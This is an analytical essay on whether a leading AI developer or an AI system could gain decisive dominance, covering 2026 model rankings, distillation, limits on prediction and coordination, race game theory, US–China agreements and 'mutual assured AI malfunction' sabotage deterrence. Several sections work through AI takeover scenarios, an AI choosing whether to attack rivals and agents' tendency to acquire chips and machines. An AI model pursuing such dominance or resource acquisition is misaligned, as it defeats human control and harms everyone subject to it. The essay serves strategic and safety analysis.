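Leads among the best American developers have been short. The testing company Artificial Analysis combines many tests into a single Intelligence Index. In June 2026, Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5 scored nearly five points higher on the index than any other company's best model (Artificial Analysis, 2026). By mid-July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was within one point of it, at roughly a third of the cost per task. In the September version of the index, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored 53. In November, Google's new model ranked third, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*).

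Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are not far behind. The Chinese model Kimi K3 was within three points of Claude Fable 5 in July. In September, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 led the open models. The third-best open model scored 42, so the two leaders were at most 11 points behind the top score. The index changed between those months, so these figures cannot show whether the gap widened. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reported that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the leading models by a year or less.

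Hardware is much less evenly distributed. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, while the United States kept more advanced chips and far more of them. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, that is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

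The gap in chip production is larger still, though it may be narrowing. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large amounts, will fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. Meanwhile, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory will grow from nearly 3-fold to 9-fold. Multiplying the two suggests that its overall advantage in computing power will fall from about 200-fold to about 100-fold. This comparison covers only two companies and leaves out chips that Chinese developers buy or rent from elsewhere.

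In Sytsma's terms, China has a small technology gap and a large hardware gap. If having more chips strongly improved a country's models, the hardware gap should have produced a large technology gap by now. Either the effect is weak, or imitation has been fast enough to offset it, in which case the technology gap could grow if imitation became harder.

A small technology gap also does not guarantee economic equality. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek appeared to match leading American models at a fraction of the cost. Sytsma points out that such efficiency gains need not close the gap in deployment and cannot provide the data centres a country lacks. It might have an excellent model but too few chips for most of its companies to use it.

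A hardware gap could also open between companies within the United States. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is quadrupling each year and OpenAI's is tripling. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If both rates lasted two years, Anthropic's spending would rise by almost 80% relative to OpenAI's. So far, faster growth in spending has not given either company a lasting lead in the rankings.

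### Cheaper models and borrowed answers

Existing AI capabilities also get cheaper quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Earlier estimates collected in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. At the 13-fold rate, work that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 next year and $6 the year after.

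Falling costs make it hard for a leader to keep any fixed level of capability to itself. If that level is enough for a good defence, followers will soon be able to afford one. But they do not close the gap between leader and follower, because falling costs benefit the leader too. A company that can run its best model for a thirteenth of the price can run thirteen times as many copies on the same budget.

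Followers can also learn directly from the leader through distillation, in which developers train one model on the answers of a stronger one. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters story based on more than 300 Chinese documents, reports that the practice has spread from academic experiments to industry. In one early project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with another OpenAI model. They assembled 10,750 examples in two languages and further trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models on them.

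Copying answers appeals to developers with few chips because they can pay for a difficult answer once and reuse it many times. More recent projects also copy ways of organising work. In February 2026, researchers from the same university and the delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o to write plans for teams of programming agents, then using those plans to train a smaller model to coordinate such teams itself.

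An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it only one factor, along with advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither side offered a measurement. The second view fits better with the limits of distillation, which transfers selected skills but cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

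Whether a follower keeps up through independent research or distillation affects whether the leader can become dominant. Independent research could take a follower past the leader, and would continue even if the leader stopped sharing anything. Distillation alone only keeps a follower close behind, and only while it can obtain the leader's outputs. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models to train competitors, but a determined follower can ignore the terms. Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique, but said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft.

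A leader could stop distillation by keeping its best model private, but it would lose the income from selling access and the chance to learn from how customers use the model. In Sytsma's equations, imitation would slow down, but the deployment gap would shrink and contribute less to better technology. Keeping the model private becomes more attractive if the model is most valuable as a researcher inside the company, as it would be in a software-driven intelligence explosion.

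### Whether small public gaps hide larger ones

Public rankings compare the models that companies have chosen to show. For an attack or an intelligence explosion, the models they have internally matter, and these can differ considerably from the public ones. Suppose a leader finishes a model in July and releases it in January, while a follower finishes an equally good one in February and releases it in March. The public sees a gap of two months, but the real gap is seven. The public gap would be accurate if both companies waited equally long before releasing their models.

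The June 2026 rankings show how much the size of a lead can depend on which models are compared. Artificial Analysis included Claude Fable 5, although nobody could use it at the time. On a test of professional work, scored like chess ratings, Fable 5 had 1818 points, the next best model, Claude Opus 4.8, had 1638, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 1531. If the scores work as they do in chess, the odds of Anthropic's best model beating OpenAI's would be about five to one with Fable 5 included and a little under two to one without it.

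This case is weak evidence of a lasting hidden lead. Anthropic had already announced the model, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol nearly matched it on the overall index a month later. OpenAI may well have had GPT-5.6 Sol, or an early version of it, while the June ranking still showed GPT-5.5. When both sides have hidden models, the public gap can be smaller or larger than the real one.

Small gaps between companies' public models are likely to be least informative when one company is opening up a large lead. Close competition pushes companies to release their models, because customers will otherwise go to a rival. A company far ahead could wait, and would have more to lose by letting others copy its work. Its lead would show up sooner in data on how companies use their chips, and on how much their unreleased models speed up research, than in a ranking.

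Secrecy could also make a leader more cautious. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's models, an AI system that does not know whether it is ahead has less reason to attack. An attack is more likely to fail, and a rival may already be preparing its own, so the system gains more from building a defence. A leader with a seven-month advantage might hesitate because it could not rule out that a rival secretly had a better model.

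## Whether greater intelligence is enough to dominate rivals

A leader with a large advantage, hidden or not, must still use it to control opponents who will resist. By Takahashi's standard, control requires an effective response to everything they might do. He gives two reasons to doubt that greater intelligence would provide such a response. Predicting opponents gets harder very quickly the further ahead one looks, and no mind can respond faster than signals can cross it.

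### Why more computing power buys little foresight

The constraint on relative advantage applies to agents that control roughly similar amounts of matter and energy. Neither can overwhelm the other, so the advantage goes to whichever better predicts what the other will do. Takahashi adds that a prediction has to reach further ahead than the opponent's response time and the travel time of signals. For example, a forecast of the next hour is of little use against an army that needs a week to redeploy.

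The cost of looking ahead can rise exponentially. Suppose a planner has ten options at each step and checks every possible sequence. Looking three steps ahead takes 1,000 checks, and looking six steps ahead takes a million. A planner with 1,000 times the computing power therefore sees only three steps further. In general, if there are b options at each step, a planner that can make C checks sees

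n = log C / log b

steps ahead. Takahashi concludes that more computing power generally brings only logarithmic gains, so an agent would need to be orders of magnitude ahead to be sure of defeating every attack.

He states this too broadly. He groups problems whose required computation grows polynomially with those where it grows exponentially, but extra computing power helps more with the first kind. If the computation grows with the cube of a problem's size, 1,000 times the computing power can handle a problem ten times as large. A good planner also doesn't check every sequence. If a better method leaves only three options worth checking at each step instead of ten, the planner can look more than 12 steps ahead instead of six with the same million checks.

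Planning a few steps further ahead than a rival may also be enough to win. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) describe "traps", structures in which a move looks attractive unless one plans past a certain depth. If a trap becomes visible only at the eighth step, a planner that sees eight steps ahead can set it for one that sees seven. In the ten-option example, seeing the extra step takes only ten times as much computing power. A rival that knew it was outmatched could hold forces in reserve and avoid moves it could not evaluate. A leader might therefore win many encounters by setting traps without having a reply to every move.

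### Forecasting a chaotic system

A leader would also have to predict its surroundings, including disturbances that nobody intended. Some of these are chaotic, which means that small errors in measuring the starting point grow exponentially. Suppose the error doubles every two days, and a forecast is useful until the error reaches some level E. If the initial error is e, the forecast lasts

t = 2 × log₂(E/e) days.

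Each tenfold gain in the precision of the initial measurement adds about 6.6 days (2 × log₂(10)).

| Gain in initial precision | Extra days of useful forecast |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 6.6 |
| 100 times | 13.3 |
| 1,000 times | 19.9 |
| 1,000,000 times | 39.9 |

These figures are realistic for weather. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* gives a doubling time of two to three days for errors in the model that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1969. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, cite a 2019 estimate that a tenfold cut in the initial error would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics from about 10 days to about 15. Further cuts may eventually add nothing, because the smallest errors in the atmosphere seem to grow fastest.

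Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that chaos limits even a mind with unlimited computing power. Heninger (2023) calculates that in pinball, uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk, so an initial uncertainty the size of an atom becomes as large as the disks after 12 bounces. Heninger and Johnson think some important aspects of human behaviour are probably just as unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate. This is a judgement, because nobody knows how much chaos in individual neurons affects what a person does. But much of what people do is clearly predictable, and Pruet and colleagues report that AI can now forecast world events about as accurately as experts.

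Hurricane forecasts give an idea of what AI adds in practice. eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP, reports that three-day forecasts from Google DeepMind's model are now as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. If errors double every two days, cutting the initial error by about 30% would add the same extra day. The gain is modest, as expected from the logarithmic argument.

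But AI weather models gained the extra day while using far less computing power than models that solve the equations of physics. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace the accuracy of such models to training data that omit the small, fast processes in which errors grow most quickly. The models therefore learn only the average effect of those processes on large weather systems. Ignoring unpredictable detail can sometimes extend a forecast. In a simplified mathematical atmosphere, an AI model trained on every detail was about seven times less accurate at predicting the large-scale pattern than one trained on the large scales alone.

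Weather forecasts may still have much more room for improvement. Vonich and Hakim took 732 forecasts by an AI weather model called GraphCast and adjusted the starting data so that the forecasts better matched the weather that followed. This cut the error at ten days by 86%, and in a smaller set of forecasts some skill lasted beyond 30 days. Nobody can make these adjustments in advance, because they depend on knowing what happened. When Vonich and Hakim put the same adjusted data into a second AI model, the error fell by at most 21%, so many of the adjustments probably corrected GraphCast's own faults.

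### Winning without predicting everything

Nobody has to predict a system completely to get what they want from it. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, an essay posted on LessWrong, argues that the argument from chaos would also imply that people can't carry out plans. Ruling out a takeover would require showing that people have already found nearly all the useful regularities in the world and that there is no way around the chaotic parts.

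One way around the limits on prediction is to control what happens. A double pendulum swings chaotically, but vibrating it fast enough holds it upright. A commenter on *You can't predict a game of pinball* argues that better control over outcomes reduces the need for accurate long-range forecasts. Professional pinball players catch the ball with the flippers and aim for ramps that return it, so they seldom need to know where a series of bounces would end. In the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, another commenter expects a capable system to choose plans that don't depend on things it can't predict.

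History supports this reply. Wu, who doubts that one AI would dominate, accepts that Europeans with better ships and guns easily defeated peoples who lacked them. The Europeans won without being able to predict each move their opponents would make.

But an opponent, unlike a pendulum, can be unpredictable on purpose. Suppose a weaker power tosses a coin to choose which of two roads each supply convoy takes. An attacker with enough troops to block only one road will stop half the convoys, however intelligent it is, while an attacker with enough troops for both will stop them all without predicting anything. Takahashi's argument is therefore strongest when the two sides have similar resources, which is the condition he attaches to it.

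### Outward and inward explosions

A leader could escape that condition in two ways. It could gain control of most of the world's computing resources, which Takahashi calls an outward intelligence explosion. Or it could renew its own hardware and so expand its initial advantage exponentially, which Takahashi calls an inward one.

He thinks the outward route is very demanding. The agent has to take computers from owners who may resist, which is hard while its foresight is only slightly better than theirs. It then has to coordinate machines that are far apart. On the inward route, the main question is when a machine could improve its own hardware, which depends on how long chips take to design and make.

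Logarithmic returns would offer much less protection under exponential growth. Suppose a leader doubles the precision of its measurements every month and a follower does so every two months. In the two-day example, the leader's forecasts get two days longer each month and the follower's get one day longer, so the gap widens by a day every month. This assumes that better hardware can keep improving precision. In the real atmosphere, physical limits would stop the improvement at some point.

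Computing power also has uses with much better returns than prediction. Twice as many chips can run twice as many AI programmers, engineers and machine operators, which up to a point produce twice as much. A leader that greatly outproduced its rivals could block both roads instead of predicting which one a rival would take. The logarithmic returns to prediction therefore limit how well a leader can outguess its opponents, but not how much force it can use against them.

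### The speed of light

Takahashi's constraint on locality limits how quickly an agent can respond. An agent that makes unified decisions has to bring together information from all its parts, and no signal can travel faster than light. Light takes about 67 milliseconds to travel half the Earth's circumference, about 20,000 kilometres.

| Distance | One-way signal | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|
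| Across a 300-metre data centre | 1 microsecond | 2 microseconds |
| Halfway round the Earth | 67 milliseconds | 133 milliseconds |
| Earth to the Moon | 1.3 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| Earth to Mars | 3 to 22 minutes | 6 to 44 minutes |
| The Sun to the nearest other star | 4.2 years | 8.5 years |

A mind that consulted machines on the far side of the planet before each decision could make at most seven or eight decisions a second. A rival inside one data centre could send a signal across it and back about 500,000 times a second. That difference could decide a fight between computer programs, but it hardly matters against governments and armies, which take hours or days to respond.

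The agent could reduce the delay by stationing copies of itself around the world in advance and letting each act on its own. The copies would need to share information, and Takahashi cites two theorems about what such a system can guarantee.

The first is the CAP theorem, named after consistency, availability and partition tolerance. The computer scientist Eric Brewer introduced the idea in 2000, according to Gilbert and Lynch's *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem*. Consistency means that every copy behaves as if there were a single, up-to-date record. Availability means that every request to a working copy gets an answer. Partition tolerance means that both properties hold even when the network loses messages between parts of the system. The theorem is that no system can guarantee all three.

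The theorem has a short proof. Suppose that two copies of an agent, in London and Tokyo, share one reserve force, and someone cuts the connection between them. London sends the force to the Atlantic, and Tokyo then receives a request for it. If Tokyo answers at once, it may promise the same force to the Pacific because it doesn't know about London's order, and their records would then conflict. If it waits for the connection to return, the request goes unanswered until then. Designers can't rule out such breaks in connection, called partitions, according to University of Washington course notes, so they can only choose whether to risk a conflict or a delay when one happens. The theorem is therefore not a free choice of any two properties out of three, as people often summarise it.

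The second theorem, known as FLP, concerns agreement. In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1982) considered a group of computers that have to agree on one of two values when messages can take any length of time to arrive. They proved that if even one computer may fail, every fixed procedure could run forever without reaching agreement, because a computer that has stopped looks the same as one whose message is late. This means agreement can't be guaranteed, so Takahashi overstates the result when he writes that one failure makes agreement in finite time impossible. The guarantee returns if messages always arrive within a known time, and practical systems usually reach agreement by setting time limits or making random choices.

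Neither theorem seems likely to prevent domination on Earth. Takahashi grants that a system can often avoid both problems by waiting for a failure to be repaired, and a delay of seconds or minutes is short by the standards of human politics. Copies with the same goals could also divide the reserve beforehand, so that the copy in London controlled one half and the copy in Tokyo the other. This would make the force less flexible, but human commanders have long accepted that. The theorems apply equally to a coalition of rivals, whose members also have to agree on what to do and may not trust one another. The theorems matter most if the opponents are fast machines or if a war has cut communications for a long time.

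Between stars, the same limits are severe. Suppose a colony 4.2 light-years away rebels. The home government learns of it 4.2 years later, and a fleet travelling at a tenth of the speed of light takes another 42 years to arrive, so the rebels have 46 years to prepare. If the colony had to ask permission before acting, it would wait more than eight years for every answer, so no central authority could govern this way. It could instead send out copies of itself that already shared its goals, with loyal forces to defend them. By Bostrom's broad definition, the whole system might still count as a singleton if the copies did not change over thousands of years.

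### Lock-in by chance

A lead gained by luck can become one of Takahashi's "frozen accidents" only if the leader makes it decisive before its rivals catch up. Suppose the leader is 16 times as capable as its closest rival, or four doublings ahead, and imitation halves the number of doublings every year. If the leader must be at least four times as capable, or two doublings ahead, to complete a takeover, it has one year. If it had begun 256 times as capable, or eight doublings ahead, it would have two years. Multiplying the initial lead by 16 adds only one year, while a rival that copies twice as fast cuts the time in half. How quickly the leader can act, and how quickly others can copy, may therefore matter more than the size of the discovery.

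The Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* quotes a letter in which the technology writer Dan Wang makes a similar point. He expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely if American ones build superintelligence. Unless the advantage is immediately decisive, he sees no reason to assume that the United States could keep a monopoly, since it could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb. Sam Roggeveen, who wrote the article, says that being first to have the bomb mattered greatly during the Second World War, when the United States was already fighting an enemy without one. A chance lead is most dangerous at such a time, when someone is ready to use it. Roggeveen finds it less clear that being second, third or fourth made much difference in the Cold War.

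### Attack and defence

How much superiority a leader needs also depends on whether attack or defence is easier, and this differs between kinds of conflict.

Recent findings in cryptography show how greater intelligence can suddenly help attackers. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and had always been there. Ten months earlier, Pruet and colleagues had listed breakthroughs in code-breaking among the advances that could upset the military balance.

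Defenders in this case can switch to the newer post-quantum standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers. These standards rely on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. But someone who finds a flaw can exploit it at once, while everyone else has to replace their systems. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to move their systems over several years and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. New encryption also can't protect messages that an adversary has already recorded in the hope of reading them later.

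The two companies reported their findings to the American government and restricted access to them. A leader that wanted to dominate would keep such findings secret and use them. Pruet and colleagues warn that research inside a small data centre may be almost impossible to see from outside, so rivals might get no warning. But the two companies found weaknesses independently within months of each other, which suggests that a monopoly on such discoveries may not last long. A leader could also read a rival's messages, or even disable its networks, without controlling its territory, and a government that can operate its most important weapons without a network can still resist.

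Nuclear weapons favour the defender because even a much weaker country can retaliate with more damage than an attacker would accept. To prevent this, the attacker has to destroy or disable almost all of the defender's nuclear weapons at once. Suppose a country has five missile submarines at sea and an attacker has a 90% chance of finding each. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only a 59% chance of finding all five. To be 99% sure of finding them all, it needs a 99.8% chance for each. Takahashi's demanding standard is right here, because a single missed submarine could destroy several cities.

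The chances would not be independent if one discovery made the whole ocean easier to search. Pruet and colleagues imagine that AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times as fast by 2030. The field would then advance by a century by 2040, while navies plan to keep submarines in service for decades. Three NATO countries and Russia depend on such submarines to deter a nuclear attack. Faster research could also make submarines harder to find, but only countries with access to that research would benefit. The nuclear balance may therefore be more likely to survive if science speeds up everywhere than if it speeds up in only one country.

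Industrial power works more slowly. Pruet and colleagues note that general-purpose technologies and long-run economic strength have often changed the balance of power more than any particular weapon. The marine chronometer, for example, was made for commercial navigation, but it let European navies reach countries that had been safe from them. An economy that pulled far enough ahead could build more of every weapon than its rivals and would not need to outthink them.

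A large material advantage has not been enough to dominate rivals so far. In 2016 the United States spent $78.1 billion on defence research and development, more than seven times as much as all the other members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, combined. It still could not dictate to Russia or China, which have nuclear weapons and are not OECD members. Nobody knows how well AI computing power would translate into military power, either. Pruet and colleagues leave open whether a country with ten times an adversary's AI computing power could make discoveries decisively faster.

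Armed forces also need time to put their scientists' discoveries to use. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that a feast is no use to someone whose jaw is wired shut. A superintelligence that ran its own factories and weapons would avoid much of this delay, but it would have to build them first. Rivals could see such a large build-up while they were still able to attack it.

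## Whether agreements, deterrence or design can stop a leader

Rivals who can see a leader building new factories and weapons still need a way to stop it. They could agree beforehand that nobody will seek a decisive strategic advantage, or threaten to sabotage anyone who does. Developers could also build AI systems that don't tend to gather the resources needed for dominance.

### The incentive to defect

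Two powers, A and B, can each hold back from building superintelligence or race to build it. If one races alone, it wins a prize worth 100 and the other gets nothing. If both hold back, each gets benefits worth 60 from weaker AI. If both race, each has an even chance of winning the prize but loses 20 to the expense and danger of hurrying, so the race is worth 30 to each. A's payoff comes first in the table.

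| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 60, 60 | 0, 100 |
| A races | 100, 0 | 30, 30 |

A does better by racing whatever B does, getting 100 instead of 60 if B holds back and 30 instead of 0 if B also races. B is in the same position, so both race and get 30 each, when they could have had 60 each by holding back. Repeated interaction can make cooperation worthwhile in games like this one, but it helps little when a single successful defection leaves the other side unable to retaliate.

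Inspections change the calculation. Let q be the chance that inspectors catch a secret project early enough for the other side to join the race on equal terms. Cheating on an agreement is then worth

30q + 100(1 − q).

Cheating is worth 65 when q is 50%, which is still more than keeping the agreement is worth. At 80%, cheating is worth only 44, so both sides do better by keeping the agreement. The break-even value of q is about 57%, and it rises with the size of the prize.

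| Prize for winning | Value to each side if both race | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 33% |
| 100 | 30 | 57% |
| 120 | 40 | 75% |
| 150 | 55 | 95% |
| 160 | 60 | 100% |

If the prize is worth more than 160, both sides would rather race than keep even a perfectly policed agreement. A government that expects the first superintelligence to rule the world will therefore be very hard to hold to an agreement. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, splits the American case for racing into four claims: that AI could give a state a decisive advantage, that it would be good for the United States to have one, that the country could get it soon enough to make racing worthwhile, and that racing is still the best choice once rivals react. People usually argue about the last claim and take the other three for granted. A government that doubted the third would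 value the prize less, which would make an agreement easier to keep.

Winning is also worth less if the winner might lose control of its AI. A government that expects to cheat undetected will do so as long as the risk is below 40%, if it considers losing control no worse than losing to its rival (a payoff of 0). If it rates losing control at −100, it will cheat only when the risk is below 20%. An essay that Mateusz quotes calls this kind of contest a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either finishes. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, an AI safety researcher, a former head of Google and an AI entrepreneur (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) fear that governments will not see it that way. They recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and think officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control. By comparison, before the first atomic test, the physicist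 Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

Good inspections do not guarantee an agreement. With detection at 80%, if A expects B to cheat, holding back is worth 24 to A and racing is worth 30. It is now stable for both sides to hold back, but also for both to race, and which occurs depends on what each side expects of the other.

The two sides are also more likely to reach a deal before one of them is clearly ahead. A leader with a 90% chance of winning expects 70 from the race (90 minus the 20 it loses by racing) and will refuse a deal worth 60, which it would have accepted when the odds were even. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, accordingly lists power-sharing agreements among the solutions that are feasible only if people work on them before the explosion.

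The hard part of an agreement in practice is verifying it. Hendrycks and colleagues call a treaty without verification "toothless", because armed forces want the capabilities it would ban and each side would suspect the other of secret work. Inspectors can count chips, but a dangerous training run may use the same chips as an ordinary one, and a human inspector who examined the code might leak its secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could instead read the code and commands on site and report only whether the facility was creating a forbidden kind of model. They describe this idea as speculative, and both sides would have to trust the AI system.

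### What governments and companies agreed in 2026

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits and to open a communication channel for serious incidents, which some compared to the Cold War's "red telephone". Nobody explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The two governments' statements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical. The main difference is that the White House uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese State Council uses "AI".

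In November Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Afterwards the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Bessent described the agreement as covering "any military decisions" and then as covering major military operations, which is much narrower. He counted it among the trip's major achievements, but Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it will work.

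None of this changes the payoffs in the game, because neither country accepted a limit on what it may build or let the other inspect anything. Even if a human must approve every attack, that human could be the leader of a state bent on domination. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Bessent called America's lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The incident channel could still help in a crisis, when one side might mistake an accident for sabotage.

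Companies face the same incentives. In July 2026 senior employees of several leading AI developers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" in a signed statement and called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. In an essay published on September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the whole industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to their chatbots sued the companies, arguing that rivals who agree to progress more slowly than competition would make them are giving customers less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press).

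The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down on its own, though the game makes that choice unattractive. They also don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and wanted the government to mediate talks between the companies, or at least enable them. If the plaintiffs win, American companies will need the government's help to restrain one another. They probably needed it anyway, because public statements of support don't let a company check what happens inside a rival's data centre. That help would not cover companies abroad, so restraining them would require an agreement between governments.

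### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Rivals who can't agree might still try to deter one another with threats. Hendrycks and colleagues call their version of deterrence "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. The rivals have reason to do so whether or not the state could control its AI, because they would otherwise be at the mercy of either the state or the AI.

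The means of attack form a ladder:

1. Spies learn what the project is doing by breaking into its staff's messages and devices.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly damage it, for example by corrupting training data so that the finished model performs poorly.
3. Open cyberattacks disable the data centre's cooling or its power supply.
4. Missiles or other weapons destroy the data centre or its power station.
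5. The conflict widens to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

The closest precedent for sabotaging AI training is Stuxnet, the computer worm that covertly damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment equipment. Training is well suited to covert sabotage because a disappointing model may not arouse suspicion. Its results are hard to predict even when nothing has gone wrong.

Hendrycks and colleagues believe MAIM already describes relations between the AI superpowers, because attacking a project is much easier than protecting it. No one can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could sabotage it during construction, or threaten something else the builder valued.

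They use this argument against proposals for an American "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence in a guarded desert compound. Satellites would easily find the compound, and China would not wait for the project to succeed. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman reach a similar conclusion in *The Manhattan Trap*, which Mateusz summarises. The usual case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally. If both assumptions hold, rivals also have a strong reason to attack before the leader finishes. Even a state that expects to win the race might strike first to remove the remaining chance of losing.

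Unlike nuclear deterrence, MAIM requires a state to attack first, based on its estimate of what a rival's project is about to become. If it waits, it may lose the ability to respond, whereas a nuclear power can wait until it has been attacked and then retaliate with the weapons that survived.

### Detection, thresholds and escalation

Such an estimate requires knowing about the project, and satellite images would show nothing new during a software-driven intelligence explosion. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that spying on most AI companies takes only one undiscovered flaw in Slack or the iPhone. That may be true of companies now, but a government serious about dominance would guard its project much better. Confirming a suspicion can also be slow. After a Soviet scientist defected in 1989 and described a secret biological weapons programme, it took more than a year to get foreign inspectors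 into its laboratories, and a leader in AI might need less time than that to become dominant.

A state that finds a suspicious project has to decide how much danger justifies an attack. Suppose a rival's success would do 100 units of harm if the project were dangerous, and that an attack is certain to work. Attacking makes sense when 100 times the probability that the project will succeed and be dangerous exceeds the harm from the attack. A deniable cyberattack that does 5 units of harm is worth launching once that probability passes 5%. If a missile strike does 60 units because it may start a war, the probability must pass 60%, by which time it may be too late. Low-harm sabotage makes the threat believable, but it also encourages attacks on projects that are very probably harmless. The danger of false alarms grows with the number of rivals, since any one of them can act. If each of three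 rivals independently has a 10% chance each year of mistaking an ordinary project for a bid for dominance, there is a 27% chance that at least one will do so in a given year.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and call setting thresholds a "wicked" problem, meaning one with no final solution. They recommend that governments make the steps of escalation clear to one another and use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so that rivals can tell a bid for superintelligence from a data centre that serves ordinary customers. A leader could still advance in steps that are each too small to justify an attack.

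*Against racing to AGI* treats deterrence as promising but warns that it could lead to escalation. If AI projects became highly resistant to hackers and other saboteurs, rivals could threaten them only with missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues want to avoid this by giving states more ways to disable a project through cyberattacks, and by placing large data centres far from cities. They also suggest an understanding between states not to fortify data centres, like the 1972 treaty that limited American and Soviet missile defences.

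That reply is weaker than the others. The treaty ended when the United States withdrew in 2002, and an understanding about data centres would need the trust and checking that deterrence was supposed to make less necessary. The reply also conflicts with another part of their strategy, which urges states to secure their models so that terrorists can't steal them. Many of those security measures would also keep out foreign saboteurs.

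Even successful sabotage may only delay a project, which keeps its researchers and their knowledge and can start again with copies of its models. *Against racing to AGI* therefore finds it implausible that deterrence would halt AI progress permanently, though it could slow both sides down, whereas a race would speed them up. Hendrycks and colleagues also speak of postponing superintelligence. Sabotage might achieve less if the project's AI was already improving itself quickly, as Sytsma found for measures that a follower takes late. MAIM is most useful if states use the delay to set up inspections and agreements, which would make sabotage less necessary.

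### AI systems that do not seek resources

Treaties and threats are aimed at governments and companies. Takahashi suggests that whether the outcome is a singleton or multipolar may instead depend on the AI systems themselves. An agent that predicts its surroundings better is more likely to achieve its goals, almost whatever they are. More computing power, more sensors and more machines to control improve its predictions, so autonomous agents will tend to acquire them. If designers could limit this tendency, no agent would try to become dominant, even if it could.

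Suppose an AI system runs a delivery service. It delivers 90% of parcels on time with 10 chips, 99% with 100, and 99.9% with 1,000. If its only goal is punctuality, it will always seek more chips. Its designers could limit this by subtracting a penalty from its score for each chip it uses.

| Chips | Score with no penalty | Penalty of 0.01 a chip | Penalty of 0.2 a chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 89.9 | 88 |
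| 100 | 99 | 98 | 79 |
| 1,000 | 99.9 | 89.9 | −100.1 |

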